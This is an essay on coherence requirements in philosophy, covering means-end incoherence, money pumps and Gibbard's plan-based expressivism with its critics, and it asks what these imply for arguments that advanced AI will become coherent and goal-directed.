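# Expressivist and planning-based accounts of rational coherence, and what they mean for coherence arguments about AI

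## Coherence requirements and the arguments about AI that use them

A coherence requirement is a claim that a certain combination of attitudes is irrational, whatever the merits of each attitude taken alone. For example, if someone intends to spend tonight in Boston and also intends not to, we can tell that the combination is irrational without knowing anything about Boston or the person. Philosophers study these requirements under the name of structural rationality, and they disagree about what makes the combinations irrational and whether anyone has a reason to avoid them. These questions also matter to writers on AI safety, some of whom argue from requirements on preferences to conclusions about how advanced AI systems will behave or how people ought to build them.

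Means-end incoherence is a little more complicated than the Boston traveller's contradictory intentions. Roughly, it is intending an end without intending the means one believes necessary. For example, a man intends to shop for groceries today and believes that he must get on his bike now to do it, but does not intend to get on his bike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines it more exactly, with E for the end and M for the means: an agent is incoherent in this way if she intends at a time t to E, believes at t that she will E only if she intends at t to M, and does not intend at t to M. This definition excludes cases that only look incoherent. A traveller who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get her there may sensibly refuse to fly, since she can take a boat. A dentist who knows that pulling a tooth will hurt need not intend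 the pain, because the tooth will come out whether she intends the pain or not. A new doctoral student who intends to get the degree need not yet intend to file the final paperwork if he trusts himself to intend it when the time comes.

An agent with cyclic preferences prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ordinary tastes can produce such a cycle, even when none of the preferences looks odd on its own. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference that a single lump of sugar makes and who prefers less sugar when she tastes no difference. So she prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three to one.

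In all these cases an observer can find the fault without taking sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will want him to drop the first belief and an anarcho-capitalist the second, but both can agree, as can someone with no view on taxation, that the two beliefs are inconsistent. By contrast, a man who intends to bet his life savings on a horse may have attitudes that fit together perfectly. His plan is flawed because he has strong reasons against it, and an observer has to know something about horses and money to see that.

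### Attitudes that clash, and reasons to change them

The fact that someone's attitudes clash does not by itself show that she has a reason to change them. Stephen Darwall argued for this distinction in 1983 with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts. Jo intends to murder Jay as violently as possible and thinks that nothing would be more violent than a cleaver, yet has no intention of using one. Jo is irrational. But if the irrationality consisted in ignoring a reason, Jo would have acquired a reason to use a cleaver merely by deciding to commit murder. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and few of them accept it. Darwall avoided it by treating the requirement Jo violates as one of coherence alone, with no consequences for what Jo has reason to do. John Broome and others read the requirement as having "wide scope", meaning that it applies to the whole combination of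 attitudes, so Jo can satisfy it just as well by giving up the intention to kill Jay as by intending to use a cleaver.

Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational?*, argues that people have no reason in general to satisfy even a wide-scope requirement. He finds it unclear what the reason would be, and he observes that people do not usually treat coherence as a reason. They believe something because of the evidence, not because the belief would fit with their other beliefs. On his account, the pressure they feel to be coherent comes from their own beliefs about what they have reason to think or do. Other philosophers have tried to supply the missing reason. Michael Bratman proposes that people have a reason to govern themselves, and that a means-end incoherent person is failing to do so. Jonathan Way points to the effort that a person wastes on an end while not intending the means to it. Such proposals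 must show both that coherence is necessary for the further good and that people always have a reason to want that good. According to the encyclopedia, none has clearly shown both.

Kolodny denies that people have a general reason to be coherent, but he thinks they have plenty of other reasons. An error theorist about reasons goes further and denies that anyone has a reason to do or believe anything.

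### A money pump

The case for a reason to be coherent looks more tangible with preferences, because incoherent preferences can cost an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay 1 coin to swap any of these for the one it prefers. It starts with A and 10 coins, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Offer | The agent gives | The agent receives | Coins left |
|---|---|---|---|
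| Start | | A | 10 |
| 1 | A and 1 coin | C | 9 |
| 2 | C and 1 coin | B | 8 |
| 3 | B and 1 coin | A | 7 |

The agent took each trade because it preferred what it got to what it gave up, including the price. It now has A and 7 coins. If it had refused every trade, it would have A and 10 coins, which it prefers. So it has done worse, judged by its own preferences alone. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump because it can be repeated, with the agent losing more coins each time.

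An agent that knows about all three offers in advance can avoid this loss. Suppose that a refusal ends the trading. The agent can foresee that it would accept the last offer if it got that far, so accepting the middle offer would leave it with A and 7 coins. Refusing the middle offer would leave it with C and 9 coins, which it prefers, so it will refuse. Accepting the opening offer therefore amounts to buying C for 1 coin. The agent is happy with that trade, so it accepts the opening offer and refuses the middle one.

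Gustafsson answers this by putting the charge first. The agent again holds A. The trader asks for 1 coin and will go away if he gets it. If the agent refuses, he will offer B for A at no charge, and if the agent refuses that as well, he will offer C for A. Reasoning backwards, the agent sees that it would accept C at the end, because it prefers C to A. In the middle it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the outset, then, its choice is between A less 1 coin and B. It prefers A to B by more than a coin, so it pays. It has bought something it already had and could have kept by refusing three times. Paying was sensible, given what the agent would have done next, and Gustafsson does not criticise the payment. His target is the set of preferences that made paying sensible. (He assumes that the agent chooses at each point by looking only at what it can still reach,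 a principle called separability, which some decision theorists reject.)

Several philosophers, including David Lewis, have doubted that the loss explains the irrationality at all. The trader has to know the agent's mind in detail and almost certainly does not exist, and it is hard to see why a loss that will never happen should make anyone irrational. On their view, the money pump only reveals a fault that was already there. One can also ask why the agent should count the loss of 3 coins against its preferences when it regarded each individual swap as an improvement. The agent's evaluations conflict, but that alone does not show which of them it should give up, or that it should give up any.

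### The argument about AI

Coherence arguments about AI have two steps. The first generalises the money pump. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) says that an entity whose preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory is liable to lose things it values. Expected utility theory is the view that a rational agent ranks its options by the probability-weighted average of the value it puts on their outcomes, and its axioms rule out cyclic preferences, among other things. The first step is easiest to defend for cycles and much more doubtful for some of the other axioms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that coherence arguments are "not as strong as the AI alignment literature has often presumed".

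People draw different conclusions from coherence arguments, and sometimes slide from one to another without noticing. One conclusion is that you have a good reason not to be incoherent. Another is an instruction not to be incoherent. A third is that you should expect reasonable creatures to stop being incoherent once they notice that they are. When the audience builds AI systems, there is also a conclusion about what to build. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs an argument that starts with what "you" are best off doing, whatever you care about, and ends with a forecast that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed.

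If the second step is read as **advice**, it means that an incoherent agent has a reason to change. The money pump shows only that the agent prefers 10 coins to 7 and ended up with 7. The advice needs a further premise, that the agent has a reason to avoid such results, and Kolodny doubts claims of that sort. The blunter "don't be like that" seems to need less support, because an imperative is neither true nor false, but an agent that asked "why not?" would still seem to be asking for a reason.

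The second step can be read as a **prediction** that capable systems will become coherent. The argument then requires a cause, such as developers training away behaviour that leads to losses, or systems noticing their losses and revising their preferences. AI Impacts concludes only that advanced AI need not be coherent but will probably be under some pressure to become so.

The evidence on whether today's more capable AI systems are more coherent is mixed. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 language models by how likely their choices were to form a cycle. On questions from the website Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. But some models strongly favour whichever option is in a particular position, and these models are also more likely to have cycles. When the models with the strongest position bias were excluded, the Quora correlation was −0.60,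 and the rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which is no longer statistically significant. On GDPval, a collection of professional work tasks, the correlation was −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be chance.

Comparing two options at a time may also make models look more orderly than they are. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used 100 "ladders" of seven graded tiers each to test whether a model's preference for a tier over a set of comparison statements rose at every step. The choices showed an ordered trend in 77.2 per cent of cases, and a fitted line that was required only never to reverse direction matched them closely. But strict step-by-step order held in only 59.5 per cent of cases on average, and in 80.1 per cent for the best configuration. A coherent evaluator would score close to 100 per cent.

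Perhaps the models have a perfectly good ranking and merely report it noisily? *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested that. Write p(A,B) for the share of trials in which a model picks A over B. If the choices come from one ranking plus independent noise, then whenever p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one half,

p(A,C) ≥ max(p(A,B), p(B,C)).

A model that picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Every model broke this condition on every dataset, by more than any single ranking with independent noise would allow, which makes it hard to dismiss the inconsistencies as noise. The result is still compatible with a decline in cycles, because a model that picked A over C only 60 per cent of the time would break the condition while still favouring A.

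Read as a claim about **design**, the second step is about what builders will or should do. Saying that they will make coherent systems, because nobody wants to buy a trading agent that a stranger can drain of money, is another prediction, this time about people. Saying that they should is a recommendation, and some researchers recommend the opposite. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for building systems with incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options the system neither prefers one nor counts them as equally good. Part of its objection is to how developers collect human preferences. They generally make people pick one of two answers, with no way to call them incomparable, and a fully rational person who has to answer this way can appear less than rational.

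Advice and the claim that builders *should* make coherent systems both seem to require a normative premise, while the predictions seem to require only psychology and economics. I would not rely too heavily on this classification.

 

An expressivist may say that the advice, properly understood, never relied on a normative fact. A prediction can involve normative judgements. If a system will fix its preferences *because* it concludes that it ought to, the prediction depends on the system drawing that conclusion, but not on the conclusion being true.

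### Expressivism and error theory

Expressivists explain what normative claims mean by the states of mind people express in making them, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* calls characteristically non-cognitive. A belief is meant to fit the world, so if the two differ, the belief is wrong. Someone who has a desire or an intention tries to make the world fit it. For an expressivist, judging that stealing is wrong is more like having a desire or an intention than having a belief. People who call stealing wrong are expressing their disapproval rather than reporting it, just as someone who cries "ouch" is expressing pain rather than reporting it. In Allan Gibbard's version the attitudes are plans, so to judge that an agent ought to give up its cyclic preferences is, very roughly, to plan to give them up if one were in its place.

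Error theorists think that normative judgements are beliefs, but false ones, just as the belief that a neighbour is a witch is false because there are no witches. PhilPapers describes the moral version, in which someone who judges slavery immoral is trying to represent a moral fact and fails because there are no moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* points out that one can think moral statements express beliefs without thinking that any of them is true. An error theory about reasons extends this to every judgement that someone has a reason to do, believe or prefer something. If it is correct, nobody has a reason to be coherent, and the advice reading, taken at face value, has a false premise.

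Error theorists and expressivists both reject normative facts, but they give incompatible accounts of normative judgements. For example, an error theorist counts the judgement that an agent has a reason to give up its cyclic preferences as a false belief about a reason. An expressivist denies that the judgement is a belief of that kind, and so denies that it is a failed description.

If error theory is true of the judgements people now make about reasons, then the plan account of those judgements is false and cannot be used to defend coherence arguments. Asking whether plan accounts can defend coherence arguments if error theory is true therefore requires specifying which judgements the error theory covers, whether the plan account describes those judgements or only ones people might adopt in their place, and whether the coherence argument is meant to support advice, a prediction or a design.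 For instance, a person could think that all ordinary talk of reasons is mistaken and still think that people make plans and that some plans conflict.

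## Gibbard's account: normative judgements as plans

The philosopher Allan Gibbard wants an account of "ought" that does not appeal to normative facts. He also wants it to allow normative judgements to contradict one another, follow from one another and combine with ordinary beliefs in an argument. This second aim bears on coherence requirements. When two beliefs conflict, at least one is false. Gibbard does not start by assuming that normative judgements describe anything, so he has to explain in some other way what is wrong with conflicting judgements.

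Gibbard developed the account over three works: a 1990 book about accepting norms, a 2003 book about plans, and a set of 2006 lectures that adjusted the plans to allow for ties.

### From accepting norms to making plans

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard proposes that someone who calls an act rational expresses her acceptance of a system of norms that permits it. It covers beliefs and feelings as well as acts. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard (2009) gives the example of natural selection. Our evidence warrants believing in it, but the evidence available to David Hume, who died in 1776, did not. In the terms of the 1990 book, a person who says this accepts norms that call for the belief given evidence like ours but not given evidence like Hume's.

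One could instead say that she is simply describing the act as having the property of being rational. Gibbard answered in 1990 that this leaves out the main point of the word, which is to endorse. *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism* makes the obvious reply that someone who thinks "rational" is a descriptive word can agree that people usually use it to endorse. Calling a kitchen knife sharp usually recommends it, but also describes it.

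A better argument starts from what a complete scientific account of human beings would contain. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2006) imagines that he helps a man in need and gets nothing out of it. A full biological and psychological account would include his thinking that he ought to help, and would explain how he came to think it. It would not include a further fact that he was right. But it would explain why creatures like us ask what we ought to do. Knowing where a lion is doesn't help an animal that responds badly, so an animal that can think needs to settle what to do as well as how things are. If questions about what one ought to do are questions about what to do, they make sense in a world that contains only the facts science describes. A realist can fairly reply that science was never meant to list every fact. But the realist must then say what the extra facts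 are and how anyone detects them, while Gibbard's account doesn't need any extra facts.

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard treats the state of mind that a normative judgement expresses as a plan. He introduces an artificial phrase, "the thing to do", and stipulates that it expresses decisions. Anyone who concludes that leaving the building is the thing to do has thereby decided to leave. Yalcin (2022) explains in *Modeling with Hyperplans* that Gibbard spends most of the book working out how a language with this phrase would behave, and asks only near the end whether our word "ought" works the same way. If the artificial phrase supports disagreement, inference and error in the way that "ought" does, then those features of "ought" are no longer evidence that it describes something, because a phrase that merely expresses decisions has them too.

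Plans also suit the purpose better than desires. There is arguably nothing wrong with having mixed feelings about courting someone. But Schroeter and Schroeter (2005), in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, point out that it is hard even to imagine a man who is planning to court Cunégonde and at the same time planning not to. If he has not made up his mind, he has no plan. Once he makes it up, he commits himself to intending nothing that would get in the way. So an expressivist who builds normative judgements out of plans starts with a state of mind that already seems answerable to consistency. (Gibbard regards the change as a development of the 1990 view. A system of norms, on his later understanding, is something one can construct out of simple plans.)

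Gibbard admits that talk of plans for feelings sounds artificial, since nobody chooses what to feel. But feelings do respond somewhat to judgement. Someone who resents a friend for taking a piece of cake he wanted may reflect that the friend had as much right to it as he did, and the resentment may subside. The judgement affects him much as a plan not to resent his friend would, if he could carry out such a plan.

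Gibbard treats a judgement about what someone else ought to do as a plan for the hypothetical case of being in that person's exact position. A chess player may think that her opponent ought to castle while hoping that he will not. She cannot decide for him, but on Gibbard's account she is planning to castle in the case where she has his position, his pieces and his aims. People can judge what the dead ought to have done in the same way, such as what Brutus ought to have done on the Ides of March. Ayars (2022), in *Deciding for Others*, rejects this part of the theory. On her account, the judgement that Mary should leave is a decision *that Mary leave*, and has nothing to do with what the thinker would do if she turned out to be Mary. Ayars's version is closer to how the judgement sounds, but Gibbard's easily explains why the chess player feels no pull towards helping her opponent find the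 move.

Gibbard's 2003 plan view had difficulty explaining ties. Someone may think that two routes home are equally good, and so that it would be okay to take either. That is a normative judgement, but it is neither a plan to take the first route nor a plan to take the second. Gibbard himself raises the objection that if plans cannot explain "okay", then perhaps the realist is right that okayness is a property we detect in acts, and "ought" just means that the act is okay and omitting it is not.

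Gibbard's solution in the 2006 lectures is to split practical thinking into two stages. First a person forms preferences, which he calls valences, among her options. If that leaves more than one option at the top, she then picks one, because she has to do something. Only the first stage is normative. To think that an act is okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it, and to think that one ought to do it is to think that doing it is okay and not doing it is not okay. Normative judgements therefore consist in "valences and restrictions on valences". The explanation still begins with what people do in reaching a decision, so Gibbard does not need to start with a property of okayness.

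### Hyperplans and the umbrella

Most people's plans are sketchy. To say what such plans imply and when they conflict, Gibbard compares them with complete ones. A **hyperplan** is a plan for every possible occasion of choice, which either permits or rejects each option on each occasion. It covers everyone's occasions, and not only those of the person whose judgements we are modelling. Yalcin gives Gibbard's formal version. A situation s consists of a possible world, a person in it and a time at which that person has a choice. Write a(s) for the set of options open in s. A hyperplan p picks out some of them as permitted:

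p(s) ⊆ a(s), where p(s) always contains at least one option.

Gibbard models beliefs and plans together. Philosophers often represent a person's beliefs by the set of possible worlds she has not ruled out. Gibbard instead uses pairs, each consisting of a world (with a person and a time marked in it) and a hyperplan, and represents her state of mind by the set of pairs she has not ruled out. She thinks it is raining if it rains in the world of every remaining pair. She thinks she ought to pack if, at every remaining pair, the hyperplan permits only options on which she packs.

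Suppose, for example, that I am about to leave the house. It is either raining or dry, and I can take my umbrella or leave it. For each kind of weather, a hyperplan permits only taking the umbrella (taking it is required), only leaving it (taking it is forbidden), or both (taking it is optional). There are three possibilities for rain and three for dry weather, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 hyperplans. Each can be paired with a rainy world or a dry one, which makes 18 world-plan pairs.

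| Claim | Rainy pairs where it holds | Dry pairs where it holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| If it is raining, I ought to take the umbrella | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Both of the above | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| I ought to take the umbrella | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| It is okay to leave the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The conditional fails only where it is raining and the hyperplan's setting for rain is not "required". There are six such pairs, so it holds at the other twelve. (This treats "if" as logic textbooks do, so the conditional holds automatically wherever it is dry.) Yalcin stresses that a hyperplan requires things only on a particular occasion, not outright. So we test "I ought to take the umbrella" at each pair by checking the hyperplan's setting for the weather in that pair. It holds at three rainy pairs and three dry ones.

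Suppose I accept that it is raining and that if it is raining I ought to take the umbrella. Only three pairs fit both premises. In all three it is raining and the setting for rain is "required", so "I ought to take the umbrella" holds. The conclusion follows from the premises because every pair that fits the premises also fits the conclusion.

Early expressivists had great difficulty with arguments of this kind. Suppose "I ought to take the umbrella" expresses a decision to take it. Someone who says "if it is raining, I ought to take the umbrella" has not decided to take it, so the words seem to express something else inside the conditional. But if they mean one thing in the premise and another in the conclusion, the argument relies on an ambiguity. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem. Schroeter and Schroeter regard consistency among plans as the key to Gibbard's solution, though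 they do not judge whether the solution succeeds completely. In the model, the words pick out the same six pairs wherever they occur. This requires a particular treatment of "not", and there is a separate dispute about whether Gibbard is entitled to it.

Judgements are inconsistent when together they rule out every pair. Suppose I accept the two premises and also think it is okay to leave the umbrella. The premises allow three pairs, but the hyperplan in each of them forbids leaving the umbrella, so no pair remains. The model does not determine which of the three claims I should give up. I might look out of the window and find that it has stopped raining, or decide that I do not mind getting wet. In this respect the model fits the wide-scope reading of coherence requirements, on which the fault lies in the combination of claims.

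The pairs also distinguish having no view about the umbrella from having decided that it is optional, two states of mind that are easy to confuse. If two people both think that it is raining, the one with no view about the umbrella leaves all nine rainy pairs open, while the one who thinks it is optional leaves only three.

Plans can also conflict in the model when they are for circumstances that the planner does not expect. A person who is sure that it is dry has ruled out all the rainy pairs, so she automatically accepts the conditional about rain, whatever she thinks of umbrellas. But she may still have a plan for rain. Of her nine dry pairs, three have "required" as the setting for rain, and six have one of the other settings. If she plans both to require the umbrella in rain and to permit leaving it behind in rain, no pairs remain, so her plans conflict.

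### What is wrong with incoherent plans

We can count pairs to find which combinations conflict, but someone could reasonably ask why it is a defect if no pair fits her attitudes. Gibbard takes up this question at the end of the first of his 2006 lectures. For beliefs, the usual answer is that an inconsistent set must contain a falsehood. Gibbard accepts that the oughts in an incoherent set of plans cannot all be true, but he does not think this is fundamentally what is wrong with the plans, since his theory does not start by assuming a notion of truth.

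Gibbard first tries the answer that incoherent plans cannot all succeed. If he plans to be in Berkeley today and on top of Mount Kenya today, and believes he cannot do both, then either the belief is false or one of the plans will fail whatever he does. This explanation is satisfying where it applies, because it identifies the fault without mentioning any norm, but it does not cover every case. No one will ever carry out a plan for what to do if one is Brutus, so the fault in a pair of such plans cannot be that one of them will fail. Other attitudes that can clash are not plans to do anything in particular. Gibbard's example is the resolve, if forced to play Russian roulette, to pay more to remove both bullets from a pistol that holds two than to remove the only bullet from a pistol that holds one.

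So he gives a more general answer. A set of plans is incoherent if no **complete contingency plan**, meaning a full plan for living, could contain them all. When the set also includes beliefs, it is coherent if at least one full plan, combined with one full way the world might be, fits everything in it. We can call plans that pass this test jointly realisable. The umbrella example applies the test on a small scale, with nine full plans and two ways for the world to be.

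A person should care whether her plans for situations she will never face are consistent, partly because Gibbard's theory depends on such plans. He explains every judgement about what another person ought to do as a plan for being in that person's position, and no one ever carries out a plan of that sort. If consistency applied only to plans that someone might carry out, thinking that Brutus ought to have stabbed Caesar would be compatible with thinking that he ought not to have, and two historians who held these opposing views would not really disagree. Gibbard also argues that judgements get their content from what they are and are not consistent with. A plan for being Brutus that ruled nothing out would have no content, because it would not be a plan to do one thing rather than another.

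This second reason is strong, but it changes the explanation. The traveller who plans to be both in Berkeley and on Mount Kenya will be frustrated, but the historian with two plans for being Brutus will not. His fault is closer to that of a person who says something and immediately takes it back. Incoherence in ordinary life usually involves both faults, so the practical one can easily make the other seem more serious. The charge of circularity depends on whether unrealisability by itself explains what is wrong with the plans or merely restates that they are inconsistent.

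The model contains a small instance of the issue. A hyperplan must permit at least one option on every occasion. Without this condition, there would be a fourth setting, forbidding both taking the umbrella and leaving it, and "I ought to take it" and "I ought to leave it" could both hold at the same pair. So the two oughts conflict only because the definition excludes a plan that forbids every option. Gibbard can defend the definition by pointing out that a person on the doorstep has to do one or the other, and a plan that forbade both would settle nothing. This defence seems right, and it relies on what plans are for.

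### Where the normative facts might creep back in

This account uses only possible situations, the options open in them, plans that permit or reject those options, and the question whether one plan could include several others. It does not appeal to normative facts. Yalcin points out that the two parts of a world-hyperplan pair differ because one of the worlds is actual, while no hyperplan is. A person's beliefs are wrong if they rule out the actual world, but nothing bears on her plans in the way the weather bears on her beliefs about the weather.

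Gibbard agrees that planning rests on intuitions, but he explains them without appealing to normative facts. Suppose a man is wondering whether to go to the shop for cigarettes. He counts it in favour that he would enjoy smoking, and against that he might suffer for it later. If he keeps asking why, he eventually reaches considerations that he weighs without a further reason. Philosophers have often called these intuitions and treated them as glimpses of normative truth, which would bring facts back into planning. For Gibbard, to have the intuition that suffering counts against an act is just to weigh it against the act, confidently and without a further reason, even when challenged. Whether to trust such intuitions is a further planning question. Gibbard argues that anyone who plans over time has to answer with a guarded yes, because she could never make progress if she had to rethink every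 earlier conclusion from the beginning.

Schroeter and Schroeter raise a different suspicion, because Gibbard ends up claiming that "the thing to do" picks out a natural property. His argument relies on a complete planner, whom they describe as the goddess Hera, who has settled what to do in every possible situation. She can plan differently for two situations only if she can tell them apart, so any difference in her plans depends on an ordinary factual difference between the situations. There must then be some property, perhaps an extremely complicated one, that belongs to all and only the acts she permits. Ordinary planners' plans are parts of complete plans like Hera's, so they too are committed to the existence of such a property.

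To show how little this gives the realist, the Schroeters introduce Andy, whose only basic plan in life is to clasp his hands as much as possible over the long run. Andy uses the word "zing" for whatever he plans to do. On Gibbard's theory, "zing" means the same as "the thing to do", and Andy disagrees with the rest of us about what to do. The Schroeters find it far more natural to say that "zing" refers to maximising hand-clasping. If that is right, "ought" refers to different properties for different people, and Gibbard has not recovered the single property that realists believe in. This matters little for the theory of coherence, because the test of joint realisability doesn't depend on that property. But Andy's plans pass that test, as may those of the man who bets his savings on a horse, so an observer who wants to say that Andy is wasting his life has to disagree with him about what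 to do.

### Plans that are not judgements

People sometimes plan to do things that they do not think they ought to do. Bratman (2007), in *Thinking How to Live and the Restriction Problem*, calls the difficulty this creates for Gibbard the restriction problem. If only some plans amount to normative judgements, Gibbard needs a restriction that separates them from the rest. Defining them as the plans that match what the planner thinks she ought to do would not help, because that is the notion he set out to explain. The difficulty arises in two sorts of case.

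The first is weakness of will. A man thinks he ought to stand up to a bully but plans to slip out by the back door. Schroeter and Schroeter use one of Gibbard's own tests against him here. Gibbard had argued that "this is truly the best thing we can do, but I don't favour it" sounds incoherent, much like calling someone a married bachelor. The incoherence goes away if we replace the vague notion of favouring with the exact one of planning. People say "I ought to do it, but I'm not going to" every day, and everybody understands it.

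Gibbard replies that such a person is of more than one mind. If every relevant part of him accepted that he ought to defy the bully, he would do it, provided he could. Since he does not, some part of him has not accepted the plan, and to that extent he does not think he ought to. Yalcin is fairly sympathetic, since models of belief face a similar problem. They represent people as believing every logical consequence of their beliefs. A common remedy is to represent a real person by several sets of possibilities, one for each compartment of the mind, and Gibbard could do the same with sets of pairs.

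The remedy is available, but it makes the link between judgement and planning hard to test, since any failure to act shows that some part of the mind disagreed. It also changes the diagnosis of weakness of will. Each part of the divided man has a set of pairs left, so neither part is inconsistent. If the man as a whole is irrational, that must be because his parts *ought* to agree, or because one person's plans have to be realisable together. Gibbard needs the second answer, which goes beyond the model of a single undivided mind.

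The other sort of case is picking. Yalcin describes crossing a room to sit on a couch. He plans to step off with his left foot, but he judges that either foot is okay. Gibbard can answer by appealing to the two stages of practical thinking, since the judgement includes the preferences but not the arbitrary pick. In 2003 he made a similar point about Buridan's ass, which starves between two equal bales of hay. A wiser ass would choose one without rejecting the other in the relevant sense.

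Yalcin grants the distinction but says that it does not solve the problem. We can easily distinguish a person who permits both feet from one who permits only the left, but no single set of pairs can represent a person who permits both *and* has decided on the left. We need one set for what he judges permissible and another for what he has decided, which means that his judgement is not the same thing as his decision.

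He also thinks that the theory gains some of its plausibility from an ambiguity. "Thinking what to do" can mean deciding how to act, or it can mean thinking what is *to be done*, which is already a normative thought. When Gibbard states his view most carefully, he says that believing a person ought to do something is requiring it of oneself for the case of being in that person's position. "Requiring" sounds much more normative than "deciding". Yalcin's own proposal keeps the hyperplans but does not identify normative judgement with planning. It treats normative judgement as a separate state that has the same logical structure as planning and does not report normative facts.

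This seems to me the right place for an expressivist to retreat to. 

Plans were attractive because, unlike mixed feelings, they are obviously subject to a requirement of consistency. If a normative judgement is instead a valence, or some third state that resembles a plan, the expressivist has to show separately that the requirement applies to that state too. There is a reasonable case for valences, based on what settled preferences do. A settled preference for taking the umbrella, all things considered, is meant to close the question of whether to take it, unlike a passing liking for walking in the rain. Two opposing settled preferences would leave that question open.

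### From complete plans to incomplete people

The means-end incoherent grocery shopper intends to shop but does not intend to get on his bike. Suppose that in every world he leaves open, every option on which he shops is one on which he gets on the bike. If he permits himself only options on which he shops, he permits himself only options on which he gets on the bike. Also planning to stay off the bike would leave him with no pairs, so that combination is incoherent on the model. But he has only failed to plan to get on the bike, and a set of pairs cannot represent that failure, because it represents him as already having that plan.

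Gibbard would say that the man is *committed* to getting on the bike. He defines commitment using hyperstates, which are states of mind that include a belief on every question of fact and a plan for every contingency. According to his Principle of Commitment, a person is committed to a claim if he would accept it in every hyperstate he could reach without changing his mind. The philosopher Adam Morton argues in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment* that the principle is false if hyperstates are the states of possible thinkers, and too weak for Gibbard's purposes if they are not.

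If every hyperstate belongs to a possible thinker with an opinion on every question, the principle has an absurd consequence. Such a thinker would notice that she had an opinion on every question and would believe that her opinions were complete, so every hyperstate would include that belief. The principle then implies that Morton is committed to believing that his own opinions are complete, even though he knows that he has no opinion about whether the next prime minister of Canada will be a woman.

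Suppose instead that we keep adding beliefs to Morton's without removing any. The result will include both the belief that the next prime minister will be a woman and the belief that he has no such belief. Nobody could function in that state. And if we admit states this peculiar, we have to admit others. One might contain a verdict on every particular act, together with the general belief that there is some act on which it contains no verdict. Arithmetic has a similar oddity, since a consistent set of sentences can include, for each number, the claim that it has a property, and also the claim that some number lacks it. A state with these verdicts and this belief would lack the general conclusions that Gibbard wants every hyperstate to contain, including the one about Hera's natural property.

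An expressivist can answer much of this by adopting another of Yalcin's suggestions. Gibbard thinks of the pairs in his model as maximally decided states of mind, whereas Yalcin treats them as abstract objects, each consisting of a way the world might be and a function from situations to options. A world in which the next prime minister is a woman and Morton has no opinion on the matter is not peculiar, although it would be peculiar for Morton to *believe* he was in one. In every world that Morton leaves open, his opinions are incomplete, so on this model he is committed to thinking them incomplete, which is the right result. The function also covers every act, because it is defined for every situation. However, the expressivist can no longer explain what a plan-laden state of mind is about by appealing to larger states of mind, as Gibbard hoped to, and needs another account of how plans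 get their content.

This answer does not settle Morton's broader point, which is that many of our plans are responses to our limitations, and that we would make very different plans if we were less limited. For example, an all-knowing being would never need a plan to check the forecast before going out. Gibbard can accommodate that example, since a hyperplan covers every situation, including not knowing whether it will rain. Limits on planning itself are harder for him to accommodate. A person's plans commit her to endlessly many conclusions, most of them useless, and she would be foolish to spend her time drawing them.

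So being committed to a plan, in Gibbard's sense, does not mean that one must form it. The grocery shopper's other attitudes rule out a plan to stay at home, and if he notices this he may well get on his bike. Or he may look at the hill, reconsider what is in the cupboard, and decide that the shopping can wait until tomorrow.

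## Consistency as part of what planning is

The man who put off his shopping could reconsider, but if he reconsidered every few minutes he would never buy any food. Michael Bratman, who raised the restriction problem against Gibbard, bases his theory of planning on facts like this. He studies ordinary plans, for this afternoon or for the next three years, and does not claim that normative judgements are plans. So if the nature of planning explains why plans should be consistent, people who reject expressivism can use the explanation too. Alex Worsnip offers a similar explanation that covers beliefs and preferences as well as intentions. Niko Kolodny thinks that nothing requires our intentions to be consistent, and that we need to explain only why something seems to.

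### How a plan works

In an example from Elijah Millgram's review of Bratman's 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Timna plans to spend the next couple of hours studying for an exam. The plan settles how she will use the time, and it stays settled unless something unusual happens, so she no longer has to compare studying with going to the gym. The plan is also incomplete, so she still has to decide where to study and which notes to read, in time to carry it out. It also rules out some options before she has properly considered them. If the restaurant where she used to work offers her a shift, she can say no without calculating what she would earn. Bratman, in his précis of the book, calls this a filter of admissibility.

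Bratman holds that planners are subject to several norms. Their plans should be *consistent*, meaning that they could carry out all their plans together if their beliefs were true. A companion norm is that intentions should add up, so someone who intends to finish a book in May and to visit Rome in May should be able to intend to do both. Plans should also be *means-end coherent*. If Timna plans to study and believes she can do so only by going to the library, she should intend to go there in good time or drop the plan. Finally, plans should be *stable*, so that planners give one up only for a special reason.

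Bratman's consistency norm is close to Gibbard's test of joint realisability, but Gibbard applies his test even to hypothetical plans, such as what to do if one were Brutus. Bratman is concerned with plans that people intend to carry out, so when two of them conflict, at least one will fail.

These norms do not apply to desires. Bratman (2016) points out in *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency* that people commonly desire things that cannot both happen, or desire an end without desiring the means. Timna may want both to study this evening and to see a film, and there is nothing wrong with that. The two desires compete until she decides, and the one that loses may linger as mild regret. A plan to study is supposed to end the competition. If she plans both to study and to see the film, she is still undecided without realising it, and she can't work out when to have dinner or tell a friend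 where to find her because the two plans imply different answers.

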